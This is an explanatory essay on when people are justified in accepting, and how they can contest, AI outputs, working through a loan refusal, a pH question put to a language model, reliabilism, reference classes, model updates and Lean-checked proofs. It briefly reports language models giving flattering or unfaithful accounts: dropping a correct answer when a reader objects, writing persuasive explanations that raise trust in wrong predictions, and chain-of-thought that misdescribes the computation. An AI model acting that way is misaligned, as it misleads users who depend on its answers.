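# Justifying and Contesting the Outputs of AI Systems

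## What it means to justify or contest an AI output

People increasingly act on scores, recommendations, decisions and answers from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They have to accept, check or dispute these outputs, usually without being able to see how the system produced them. *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita et al., 2025) describes a large-scale example, the statistical model that France's family-benefits agency, the CAF, uses to predict welfare fraud. The model covers 13 million households and flags about 100,000 of them each year for detailed investigation. In October 2024, civil society organisations attacked the model as discriminatory and ineffective.

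Philosophers have long asked what makes a belief justified, and lawyers have long asked what reasons and what hearing an authority owes the people it makes decisions about. Computer science has had a field under the name "explainable AI" since 2016, when the US military research agency DARPA called for AI systems that people could understand and trust (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, 2026). Since 2018 the European Union's data-protection law, the GDPR, has given people the right to contest certain fully automated decisions about them, though lawyers still dispute whether it also gives them a right to an explanation. These fields use the same words with different meanings, which two cases help to distinguish.

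### A loan and a chemistry problem

A woman applies to her bank for a loan. She earns 900 euros a month, has a stable job, and has two recent defaults (missed repayments) on her credit record. The bank's model estimates a 0.8 probability that she will fail to repay. The bank rejects everyone above 0.6, so it rejects her. She is the decision subject, the person the system or its owner makes a decision about. The figures follow a worked example by Tajouri and colleagues.

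The other case involves a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. A reader who knows no chemistry asks it for the pH of a 0.1-molar solution of ammonium chloride. The pH scale measures acidity, and pure water has a pH of 7. One possible reply is 7, with the explanation that ammonium chloride is a salt, that salts form when an acid and a base neutralise each other, and that the solution must therefore be neutral. Another is about 5.1, with the explanation that ammonium ions pass some of their hydrogen to the water and so make it slightly acidic. The second reply is correct. A capable model will usually get a textbook problem like this right, but both replies are short, orderly and confident, and this reader cannot tell from the reply she receives whether it is correct.

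### How a score and an answer come about

Engineers build a credit model from the records of past borrowers. Each record lists features, which are measurable facts such as income, employment, existing debt and credit history, together with what happened afterwards: the borrower repaid or did not. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, its weights, until the probabilities it computes from the features fit those outcomes as closely as possible. For a new applicant the model combines her features with the weights and returns a number between 0 and 1. In the simplest designs this is a weighted sum, for instance

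score = −0.2 × income − 0.3 × credit history + 0.5 × recent defaults,

with the features first brought to a common scale. Anyone with a pencil can redo that calculation. A neural network instead passes the features through layers of intermediate sums, with thousands or millions of weights, so that the effect of one more default can depend on everything else in the record.

A language model also computes probabilities, but over text. It works with tokens, which are pieces of text about the length of a short word. The model computes how probable each possible next token is, given the question and any text it has already produced. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. Developers set the weights by training the model to predict the next token in a large body of writing. They then train it further, partly on people's ratings of its replies and partly on problems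 whose answers a program can check. The same token-by-token procedure produces both the pH and the sentences supporting it. No separate step looks up or calculates the value unless the developer has connected the model to a search engine or a calculator.

Many current models produce a chain of thought, or step-by-step working, before the final answer. Because the model computes each token from all the text before it, this working can influence the answer, while sentences after the answer cannot have helped produce it. Even so, the working may be an incomplete or inaccurate account of the computation. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), a paper on how people respond to such text, suggests that chains of thought might become reliable accounts if they had better foundations than now exist.

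An AI system is opaque when people cannot follow the steps that lead from its input to its output. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) attributes opacity to the size and complexity of modern models and to developers who keep a model's workings as a trade secret. The people who built a credit model can understand workings that are kept secret from the applicant, but a model's size makes it opaque to them as well. Publishing every weight of a language model would therefore not help the chemistry reader follow how it produced its answer.

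Engineers have devised methods for explaining an opaque model's outputs afterwards. SHAP uses a formula from game theory to divide a prediction among the features. For the loan applicant, it might start from the model's average output of 0.4, add 0.2 for the low income and 0.3 for the defaults, and subtract 0.1 for the stable job, which gives 0.8. This sum is easy to read, but it is not the calculation the network performed. A related method, LIME, fits a simple linear model to the complex one near a single applicant. Babic and colleagues object that a straight line can touch a curve at one point but cannot follow it everywhere, so the weights in one applicant's explanation will differ from those in a similar applicant's. In their view, the result is a rationalisation made after the fact.

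### An answer is true or false; a decision also applies a rule

A refusal of credit combines a record, a prediction made from the record, a threshold, and a policy that the threshold serves, such as protecting the bank from losses and borrowers from debts they cannot repay. Because it depends on the bank's purposes, it is not true or false in the way that a statement of a solution's pH is. The bank could turn this refusal into an approval by raising its threshold from 0.6 to 0.85, without changing the model. Tajouri and colleagues distinguish a recommendation, which only suggests what to do, from a decision, which allocates something, and they note that most so-called decision tools produce recommendations. The difference matters little to an applicant if the staff always follow the recommendation.

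A decision can follow a sound rule and still be wrong about the person, most plainly when it relies on a false record. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, imagine Aisha, whose mortgage application fails because the bank's figure for her debt relative to her income is too high. That figure is out of date or contains a clerical error. Refusing people with too much debt may be an excellent rule, but Aisha does not have too much debt.

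The record may also be correct but the pattern learned from past cases may not fit the person. In Huang and Grote's example, a hospital model predicts chronic fatigue for a vegan patient because vegan diets tend to be low in iron. But the patient has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. Even if the model is right 95 per cent of the time, he has good reason to think he belongs to the other 5 per cent. The loan applicant would be in the same position if both her defaults dated from a short illness and she had paid everything on time since.

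Even a perfectly calibrated score can be wrong about individuals. If a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of default, two in ten applicants with that score would repay a loan. The bank correctly applies its rule and refuses all ten, so it never learns which two would have repaid. Those two refusals are mistaken as forecasts but correct as applications of the policy. An applicant who contests a refusal therefore has to decide whether she is disputing the record, the prediction, the threshold or the policy, whereas the chemistry reader has only one thing to dispute.

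### Explaining, justifying and persuading

An explanation is an account of how or why a system produced an output. A justification gives reasons meant to show that the output meets some standard, such as truth, law or fairness. When a lender refuses a loan, "your two defaults pushed the score above our limit" is an explanation. "Above this level of risk, borrowers tend to end up with debts they cannot repay, and the law forbids us to lend on those terms" is an attempted justification, which would fail if there were no such law. Babic and colleagues relate this difference to the philosophical distinction between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which make the action right.

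An explanation can exist without a justification, and vice versa. Babic and colleagues describe a transparent program for allocating donor organs that weighs all the proper medical factors, then lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. Everybody can explain its outputs, but that last step has no justification. Conversely, Tajouri and colleagues describe a company whose software rejects job applicants from outside a wealthy neighbourhood. The company says it hires locally to strengthen the community, which is a respectable reason but may have played no part in the choice. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that decision subjects want to know why their outcome is right as well as how the system produced it, and that most explainable AI tools address only the second question.

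"Justification" can also mean, more widely, the case for using a model at all, across everyone it will be applied to. Huang and Grote reserve the word for this case, which rests on the model's overall reliability and fairness. A bank can have an excellent case for using its model and still be wrong about Aisha.

Something is persuasive if it makes people more likely to accept an output, whether or not the output is right. The chemistry reply that ends in 7 is persuasive to a reader who remembers that acids and bases neutralise each other. Some writers define justification in a similar way. For Tajouri and colleagues, a justification succeeds when the recipient can endorse the reasons through deliberation and so finds the decision legitimate. This requires more than simple acceptance, but success still depends on the recipient's agreement, and she may deliberate carefully on a false premise.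 For example, an applicant can agree that two defaults are too many without learning that one of them belongs to somebody with the same name.

Experiments show that the gap matters in practice. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants who saw only an AI system's predictions relied more on the accurate ones than on the inaccurate ones. Explanations written by a language model increased reliance overall, but they increased it at least as much for inaccurate predictions as for accurate ones. This analysis was exploratory, so it shows that the effect can happen but not how often. Even a truthful explanation would not be a complete safeguard, because, as *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* points out, an explanation can faithfully describe how a system reached a wrong output.

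### Contestation and recourse

Contesting an output means challenging it as wrong or wrongly made in order to get it corrected. Recourse takes the present decision as correct and is what a person can change about herself to get a different one next time. Huang and Grote add that advice on recourse assumes a loan applicant and lender are cooperating, while someone who contests a decision starts by suspecting that the lender has made a mistake, one it may have an interest in hiding.

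"You should increase your monthly income by 100 euros" is useful advice if the refusal was right, but if the bank has the wrong record, the applicant would be earning extra money to make up for a clerical error. Sometimes the same sentence can both advise the applicant and help her find an error. Suppose the bank tells Aisha that it would have approved her with a debt-to-income ratio below a certain figure. She might start paying off debts, but she might also work out her ratio, find that it is already below the figure, and discover the error. Huang and Grote do not think applicants can count on this, since nothing ensures that the bank will pick a sentence that exposes its mistake. They suggest it would be simpler for the bank to show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

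For the chemistry reader, contesting an answer means telling the model it is wrong, asking it to show the calculation, or checking a textbook. No official hears her case, and any correction may be just another answer from the same system. Recourse has no counterpart here, because nothing she could change about herself would alter the pH. Definitions of contestability differ on what a person needs before she can contest a decision.

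Explanation and contestation are also separate in practice. Schmude and colleagues cite one study in which explanations alone did not prompt participants to question how the decisions were made, and another in which participants challenged the system after learning what changes to the input would have altered its output.

### Being justified and justifying

In *Concepts of Epistemic Justification*, the philosopher William Alston (1985) warned against confusing being justified in a belief, which is a state a person is in, with justifying the belief, which is something she does for an audience or for herself. Someone who sees milk on the table is justified in believing that it is there, even if she has not shown anything to anybody. Alston described this state as a favourable position relative to the aim of having many true beliefs and few false ones, and said that it comes in degrees, depending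 on the amount and strength of the evidence.

Strictly, then, "justified" describes the reader's acceptance of 5.1. The output itself is justified only in the derived sense that someone who accepted it on the available grounds would be justified in doing so. If a chemist accepts the number after redoing the calculation and a layman accepts it because he likes the tone of the reply, only the chemist is justified. The grounds must make the output likely enough to be right for the purpose at hand, so accepting the number for a solution that goes into a patient's vein requires stronger grounds than accepting it for a quiz. In the loan case, a bank officer may accept the score and the applicant may accept the refusal, each on different grounds. An applicant who drops the matter because the appeal form is too long has complied with the refusal, which is different from accepting it.

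Language models separate the activity of justifying from the condition of being justified in an unusual way, because they can produce justifications with almost no effort. A model can write a derivation for 7 as easily as for 5.1. Such stated reasons (the text or data offered in support of an output, good or bad) show that the model has performed the activity, but they do not make the reader justified in accepting the output.

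Leite (2004), in *On Justifying and Being Justified*, thinks Alston separated being justified too sharply from the activity of justifying. He proposes that being justified ordinarily means being able to defend one's belief adequately when asked under appropriate conditions. His example is a man who insists on a surprising claim, gives reasons that plainly fail to support it, and has no reply when someone points this out. It would be dogmatic of him to keep insisting, and it seems odd to say that he might still be justified. Alston held that people can be justified in beliefs they cannot justify, and Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, likewise declined to assume that a justified believer can state a justification.

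Alston and Leite disagree less about the chemistry reader than they appear to. Leite's condition need not require her to derive the pH, and it might be an adequate defence that she compared the value with a reference table. Both philosophers would also fault a reader who has that table open but believes the reply because it sounds confident, since she does not base her belief on the good evidence she has. They disagree about a reader whose long experience with a system is good evidence that it is reliable on such questions, but who cannot put that experience into words. Alston's view allows that she may be justified, while Leite's ordinarily does not. The case of a bank officer who has to answer to an applicant is different because his job includes giving reasons for the refusal, whatever his private grounds for trusting the score.

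Justifying and contesting AI outputs raises three questions. What justifies a person in accepting an output when she cannot follow the steps that led to it? What information, grounds, proof and forum does she need to challenge it? And does demanding reasons or raising a challenge make outputs right more often? It might not, because reasons may only make a wrong output easier to accept, and challenges can overturn right outputs as well as wrong ones. For example, a language model that has correctly answered 5.1 may apologise and change its answer to 7 if the reader objects.

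## When it is reasonable to believe an opaque system

The chemistry reader cannot follow the computation behind the pH she receives, and neither can the engineers who built the model. Some writers conclude from this alone that people cannot be justified in accepting such a system's outputs. Their argument has two premises:

1. A person is justified in believing the result of a process only if she has access to the steps that led to it and can check them.
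2. Nobody can do this for the steps inside a large neural network.

If both premises are true, a doctor is not justified in believing a neural network's diagnosis, however many of its earlier diagnoses were right.

### Testing the argument from opacity

Philosophers of science discussed this problem for computer simulations, such as programs that compute the course of an epidemic. Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know everything in it that bears on whether to believe the result. The process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know all of this. A secret three-term credit formula is opaque to the applicant only until the bank publishes it, but a network with billions of weights is essentially opaque to every human.

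Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, make this definition more precise. They treat the relevant elements as the steps of a justification, and they say that knowing the steps requires both access to them and the ability to survey them. A justification is surveyable if it is finite in length and someone can check it in finite time, which for humans must mean within the time and memory people actually have. People lack access to the steps if a program discards its intermediate values faster than anyone can read them. Even with a complete printout, they may be unable to survey the steps, because working through them might take several lifetimes. Some computations meet both conditions, as when someone who knows a processor's circuits writes a machine-code program to display "hello world" and can justify every step the machine then takes.

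Julian Newman objects to the second premise, at least for simulations. He regards opacity as a symptom of bad software engineering, since well-designed programs consist of modules that people can inspect and correct separately. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also creates opacity, because it deliberately hides low-level details from programmers working at higher levels. Newman's objection is even weaker for neural networks, because training sets their weights and they have no modules of the kind a programmer would write and label. The second premise is true of large networks in any ordinary sense of "can", though it is false of the weighted-sum credit score.

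The first premise is much harder to defend. A woman who recognises her sister across a room cannot list the steps by which her brain identified the face, yet she is surely justified in believing that her sister is there. Durán and Formanek draw a comparison with mathematicians, who establish truths about all the natural numbers by general methods such as induction. Mathematicians need grounds for trusting the method, but they do not need to check every number, which would be impossible. A defender could restrict the premise to machines, but would then have to explain why machines need a stricter standard than brains.

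Access to a system's steps is not enough to justify believing its output either. Recomputing the simple credit score confirms the sum, but it does not show that 0.5 is the right weight for recent defaults, or that people with high scores tend not to repay. To check this, the bank has to compare past scores with whether borrowers later repaid, and it can do the same for a neural network. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh 2024) reports a similar view from the philosopher Emily Sullivan, that evidence connecting a model to the world matters more than seeing how the model works.

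### Computational reliabilism

According to Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Durán and Formanek (2018) apply this theory to computer simulations under the name computational reliabilism. In their version, a person's belief about the results of a simulation is justified if it comes from a reliable simulation. *Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) extends the theory to algorithms in general, including machine learning. In this later version, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, meaning one that produces true outputs most of the time. "True" here means accurate enough for the purpose at hand.

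Reliability in this sense is a tendency, and a good record is only evidence of it. Goldman illustrates the difference with espresso machines. A bad machine may make one good cup by luck, which doesn't make another more likely, but a good cup from a reliable machine gives some assurance that tomorrow's will be good too. Likewise, a model that has answered ten questions correctly may have been lucky or been given easy ones. Durán wants to know how it would perform across the appropriate range of cases, including those it has not yet been given.

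People can investigate whether an opaque system is reliable without following its computation. Durán compares such a system to a microscope, which people trust because its makers used the laws of optics to build and calibrate it, its users know what they are looking for, and other scientists can accept or reject their findings. He calls these grounds for trust reliability indicators and sorts them into three families.

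- **Technical performance** covers how developers collect data, test the system, handle errors and maintain the code. A developer might compare predicted courses of a disease with the records of earlier patients. Durán's example of failure is the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine whose poorly tested software gave patients overdoses, with cryptic error messages and no backup safety mechanism.
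- **Computer-based scientific practice** covers how well the system incorporates relevant knowledge, and whether experts in the field helped to design and assess it.
- **The social construction of reliability** covers debate, replication and testing by people who did not build the system. BenevolentAI, a drug-search system, picked out the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers then warned that it might harm patients with weak immune systems, and the original team largely accepted the warning.

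Durán argues that good technical performance cannot be sufficient, using a notorious face classifier as his example. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to sort faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal", using more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of them of people without criminal convictions. The network's area under the ROC curve was 0.954. Durán takes this to mean that it classified about 95 per cent of faces correctly, but the figure is actually the chance that the network ranks a random face from the "criminal" group above a random face from the other. When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so the original network had evidently found some real difference between the two sets of photographs.

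That difference still gives nobody grounds for believing that a stranger is a criminal. Whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and Wu and Zhang had no theory connecting these with the distance between a person's eyes. The example does not refute reliabilism, even though the classifier was accurate in testing and its outputs were unjustified. The test measured how well the network could separate two particular collections of photographs, which is weak evidence about how it would do elsewhere, and Durán doubts that the accuracy would survive a larger and more varied set. He also presents the case as a failure of transparency, which seems a little unfair, because someone who learned that the network relied on the curve of the mouth would have had an excellent reason to distrust it. Looking inside a model can provide evidence about its reliability even if justification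 does not require it.

A system can also be accurate about its data but unsuitable for its use. Durán describes a network that predicted which pneumonia patients were at high risk and rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating was statistically correct, but physicians had expected predictions that assumed the same care for everybody, and the records reflected differences in care. If a hospital had sent asthmatic patients home because of their low scores, it would have withheld the care that may have kept those scores low.

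*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) adds that reliability comes in degrees and that the weight of each indicator depends on the setting. Durán admits he has no general method for weighing conflicting indicators. The tests that support a system's reliability may themselves be unreliable, which threatens a regress. For example, researchers should not trust a simulation that starts from random numbers if the program generating those numbers is faulty. Goldman's theory does not require anyone to justify the reliable process itself. Durán and Formanek do ask researchers to give reasons for trusting their tests, but concede that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

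Durán's definition also has difficulty with users who have no evidence that a system is reliable. Suppose ten diagnostic apps look alike, only one is reliable, and a patient happens to pick that one. On Durán's definition, she is justified in believing its diagnosis because a reliable algorithm produced it, yet she would have believed any of the other nine just as readily. If justified acceptance requires grounds that make the output likely enough to be right, as it does when someone must decide whether to act on a diagnosis, her acceptance is not justified. She needs some evidence that the app is reliable, though a recommendation from a hospital that tested it could be enough. Computational reliabilism is more convincing as an account of what that evidence should be about than as a complete account of when a user is justified.

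### The choice of reference class

Suppose a hospital has tested a diagnostic system and found that it is right in 95 per cent of cases. Nine-tenths of the cases are ordinary, and the system gets 98 per cent of these right. The remaining tenth are unusual, and here it gets only 68 per cent right. The overall figure is the weighted average:

0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.68 = 0.882 + 0.068 = 0.95.

In a thousand cases, the results look like this:

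| Type of case | Cases | Right | Wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 900 | 882 | 18 |
| Unusual | 100 | 68 | 32 |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |

Nearly two-thirds of the errors fall on the tenth of patients whose cases are unusual. The overall accuracy rate of 95 per cent is correct, but a patient who knows that her case is unusual should not use it, because her diagnosis has closer to a 68 per cent chance of being right. Her justification for accepting the output depends on which reference class she uses, meaning the group of cases over which she counts successes.

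The choice also affects whom to believe when a doctor and the system disagree. Suppose the doctor is right in 85 per cent of both ordinary and unusual cases. Going by the overall figures, the hospital should always follow the system, and will then be right 95 per cent of the time. If it follows the system in ordinary cases and the doctor in unusual ones, it will be right 0.882 + 0.085 = 96.7 per cent of the time. But someone has to recognise the unusual cases, and people seem to find this kind of sorting difficult. Ferrario and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of more than 100 studies in which, on prediction tasks, people working with AI systems did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

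Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, notes that one can compare a system with doctors across the whole population, in the local community, within a legally protected group or among patients with a particular disease. The system may do better in some of these comparisons and the doctors in others, and he sees no obvious reason to prefer any one comparison. He concludes that doctors cannot yet use computational reliabilism to decide what to do when they disagree with a model. Durán accepts that a system may be reliable in one place and not in another. He mentions IBM's Watson for Oncology, a cancer-treatment system reported as successful in the United States, whose recommendations in South Korea and Denmark matched local clinicians' best diagnoses only some of the time.

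A reasonable reply is to use the narrowest class that captures relevant differences and still contains enough cases to support an estimate. These conditions conflict because narrowing the class leaves fewer cases. With 100 unusual cases, an observed success rate of 68 per cent is compatible with a true rate between about 59 and 77 per cent. If only ten of the hospital's past patients had the same rare condition as the new one, the range would stretch from roughly 40 per cent to well over 90, which is too wide to be useful. Ferrario and colleagues accordingly include separate results for relevant subgroups among the indicators of reliability. This answers part of Hatherley's objection, because it prevents a good average from hiding bad results for some patients. But it does not identify a single correct class, and a hospital will sometimes have to admit that it has no useful figure for a particular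 patient.

A person cannot learn from any reference class, however narrow, whether she is one of the exceptions. In the table, 18 of the 900 ordinary cases still go wrong, and the figures do not show which ones. Every fallible method has this limit, including the judgement of the best doctor in the hospital, so it cannot be a reason for rejecting AI systems in particular. The record gives her a starting point that other evidence can overturn, such as the vegan patient's thalassaemia in Huang and Grote's example.

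The chemistry reader is worse off because she may not know enough chemistry to tell whether her question is unusual. The explanation in the reply might help her, but only if it lets readers distinguish right answers from wrong ones, a property researchers call error verifiability. Otherwise she has to rely on the overall figure, and she should use the answer only where that figure is good enough for the purpose.

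### Models that change after testing

A test result applies to a particular version of a model and particular kinds of data. Hatherley describes how both can change. A hospital might replace its record-keeping software, a wealthier population might move into the neighbourhood, or a celebrity's diagnosis might bring in many more patients who suspect they have the same rare disease. The new cases then differ from the training data, a mismatch known as dataset shift, and the model's accuracy may drop. Developers usually respond by retraining the model on newer data, which may improve its average accuracy while making some predictions worse. Even the order of the training examples can affect the final model.

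Hatherley introduces the term "update opacity" for cases where experts cannot say why the current version of a model gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. For example, a doctor might enter a patient's symptoms and receive one diagnosis, then enter identical symptoms for another patient after an update and receive a different one. The newer version is not necessarily right, so she has to choose between the diagnoses without being able to find out why they differ. Two hospitals can also get different diagnoses for the same symptoms on the same day if they have retrained their copies of the model separately.

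Updates also make a user's past experience with a system less useful. Researchers who study this use a compatibility score, the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right. Suppose the old version was right in 950 of 1,000 cases. The new one corrects 40 of its 50 errors but gets 30 previously right cases wrong. Accuracy rises from 95 to 96 per cent, while compatibility is 920/950, or about 97 per cent. A doctor who had learned when to trust the old version will now meet 30 new errors in cases she had stopped checking. Hatherley cites experiments in which teams of people and models performed markedly worse after an update and recovered only as the users learned how the new version behaves.

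The obvious answer for a reliabilist is to test the system again after each update and record which version was tested. Ferrario and colleagues include version records, monitoring and notices to users among their indicators. Hatherley thinks such measures are incomplete, because a doctor who learns that average accuracy has risen still doesn't know which of her expectations are out of date, and developers who update a model every other day are unlikely to write a useful notice each time. A doctor with a reliable list of the changed cases could manage without knowing the steps, so his objection does not show that this knowledge is necessary. But it does mean that evidence of reliability can go out of date when a model is updated. If the chemistry reader trusts a service because it gave her good answers for a year, she may now be trusting a different model from the one that gave them.

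### The comparison with expert testimony

People often believe experts whose claims they cannot check. A patient who accepts a pathologist's report has not examined the tissue and could not interpret it if she did. If she is justified in believing the pathologist without following the steps, perhaps the chemistry reader is justified in believing a language model on the same basis.

However, the patient relies on more than the pathologist's success rate. She assumes that he reports what he actually concluded and that he could lose his reputation or licence through careless work. She also assumes that other pathologists can check the slide independently and would sometimes expose a mistake. If she discovered that he wrote whatever would please her, she would have much less reason to believe the report, even if his earlier reports had been accurate.

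A credit model returns a number, which is neither sincere nor insincere, and the bank asserts something by using it. Language models are harder to classify because their replies have the form of assertions. But developers train these models partly on people's ratings, which can reward agreeable replies as well as true ones, so a confident reply does not give the same assurance as an honest expert's word. A model also cannot lose a licence, as an expert can. Its developer, or the hospital or bank that uses it, can be accountable for its outputs, provided that somebody can trace the errors and penalise the responsible organisation.

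People can check an AI system's answers independently, but it is easy to mistake repetition for an independent check. If two experts are each right 95 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in 0.25 per cent of cases. Asking the same model twice provides much less protection, since whatever caused an error the first time may cause it again. Different models may also share mistakes if their developers trained them on the same texts.

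Hatherley considers whether it is a double standard to worry about changes in models when human experts also change their minds. He answers that experts can explain why their advice has changed, that small additions to their knowledge rarely change their advice drastically, and that each expert affects far fewer decisions than a model does. His point about explanation applies better to diagnostic networks than to language models, which will answer any question about their earlier replies. But a language model produces an explanation in the same way as it produced the original reply, and the explanation may not describe what caused that reply.

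Testimony therefore supports rejecting the first premise, because people ordinarily believe what others tell them without knowing the steps behind it. It gives less support to trusting a chatbot as one would trust a pathologist. A chatbot might be better compared to a laboratory instrument that an accountable organisation has tested and vouches for. The user of such an instrument is trusting the organisation's testimony about it.

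### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a person can sometimes accept an AI system's output without trusting either the system or its owner. A proof gives the steps that support a conclusion, which are different from the steps somebody took to find the proof. The argument from opacity does not distinguish between the two. A mathematician may have had the idea for a proof in a dream, but her colleagues need only check what she wrote down. Similarly, people can inspect a proof even if the computation that produced it is completely opaque.

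Lean is a programming language and proof assistant that carries out such checks by computer. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a small core program verifies that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the earlier steps. If a step does not follow, Lean rejects the proof, however eminent or persuasive its author. No one has to survey the whole proof, which may run to many thousands of lines. People still have to trust the core program, the axioms and the computer. But these few things are the same for every proof, and specialists can examine them once, so the chain of reasons that worried Durán and Formanek is at least short here.

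On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), they concerned 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other fields. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42 per cent of the main results came with a Lean proof. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two depended on a construction that failed because of the same error. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts.

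Readers of the manuscripts without a Lean proof must either rely on the model's reliability, which is hard to estimate, or check the proofs themselves. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, but the number it failed to solve does not show how often its proofs are wrong. The three withdrawals out of 722 do not show this either, because specialists have yet to examine most of the papers. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). His concern is with the manuscripts that have not been formalised, which are the majority. Checking these by hand will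 be slow. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven that seemed relevant to him and only one with a Lean proof.

Even a successful check covers only the formal statement, which may not express what the mathematicians meant. For instance, Lean's ordinary subtraction on natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 comes out as 0. Someone who forgets this can state a theorem that looks familiar but means something else, and Lean will still verify a proof of it. A badly chosen definition can also turn a famous open problem into an easy one. Lean cannot compare the formal statement with the intended one, so a person who understands the subject has to do it. This is usually far less work than checking the proof. It also matters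 who wrote the formal version. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that, for an earlier release of ten results, the model that found the arguments also translated them into Lean, so the choice of formal statements was not independent of the model, although the check on the proofs was.

The written paper may also contain a different proof from the one that Lean checked. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge later found that the Lean proof did not match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks that the Lean code represents a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the Lean proof would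 justify a reader in accepting the theorem, but not the argument printed in the paper.

Lean cannot check every claim about the manuscripts. It cannot establish that a result is new or important, help anyone understand why it is true, or confirm how it was produced. On that last point, readers have only OpenAI's word. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the company said nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, and that Sutherland advised people to treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate them.

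Few other outputs can be checked this way. A computer could verify that the bank combined Aisha's recorded income and debts correctly and applied its own threshold to the result, but it couldn't verify from those figures that the debts were hers.

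## How to tell a justified output from a persuasive one

Most outputs come without a proof that a computer can check. The reader knows something about the system's general record, and she can read any reasons it gives for this output. Suppose the chemistry reader gets the reply that ends in 5.1 and finds its explanation convincing. She can ask whether the reply that ends in 7 would have convinced her too. If so, the fact that she was convinced is no evidence that she got the right reply.

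### The acceptance ratio

Researchers can put the same question to a group of readers. They collect answers that they know to be right or wrong, show them with and without reasons, and count how often readers accept each kind. Reasons that merely persuade raise acceptance of right and wrong answers alike, while reasons that inform widen the gap between the two. A simple measure is

acceptance ratio = share of right answers accepted ÷ share of wrong answers accepted.

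A ratio of 1 means that readers accept wrong answers as often as right ones. The ratio matters because of a standard result in probability theory, Bayes' theorem:

odds that an accepted answer is right = odds that any answer is right × acceptance ratio.

If a model is right 90 per cent of the time, the odds that any given answer is right are 9 to 1. If readers who see its reasons are as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one, the answers they accept are still right 90 per cent of the time, so reading the reasons does not help them. If they are three times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one, the odds for an accepted answer rise to 27 to 1, or about 96 per cent. The system's reliability alone may justify accepting an answer, even if the stated reasons are worthless. A persuasive output can therefore also be justified, but a reader who accepts it only because it is persuasive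 is not justified.

The ratio can mislead on its own, so it is best to look at both acceptance rates as well. If readers accept 60 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones, the ratio is 1.5. An explanation that adds 20 points to both rates lowers the ratio to 1.33, although the gap is still 20 points. A reader who accepts 3 per cent of right answers and 1 per cent of wrong ones has a ratio of 3, but she rejects nearly all the right ones.

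The test also works only when someone knows which answers are right, so a bank could run it on the loans it has made, but not on its refusals, its threshold or its policy.

### Error verifiability

A closely related measure comes from Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, who call the property error verifiability. They want to separate what an explanation contributes from what a reader could have worked out without it. So they first record a verdict on the bare answer, then a verdict on the answer with its explanation. This sorts the cases into four cells:

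| The answer is | Verdict without the explanation | What a good explanation does |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accept (a mistake) | Exposes the error |
| Wrong | Reject | Leaves the rejection in place |
| Right | Reject (a mistake) | Shows that the answer is right |
| Right | Accept | Leaves the acceptance in place |

Each cell's share is the fraction of verdicts that are correct once the reader has the explanation. The score is the average of the four shares, with each cell weighted equally regardless of how many cases it contains.

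The equal weights matter when a model is usually right. Someone who accepts everything from a model with 90 per cent accuracy gives the correct verdict 90 per cent of the time, even if she cannot detect a single error. Her shares in the four cells are 0, 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.5. A reader who ignores the explanations and repeats her first verdict gets 0, 1, 0 and 1, which also average 0.5.

The score can be rewritten in terms of acceptance. Let R be the average acceptance rate in the two cells with right answers, and W the average in the two with wrong answers. Then

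score = ½ + ½ (R − W),

so the score measures the gap between the two rates, and anyone who has the four shares can compute the ratio R/W as well. One weakness is that a reader may rework the problem while reading and correct her first verdict by her own efforts. The score then credits the explanation with her work.

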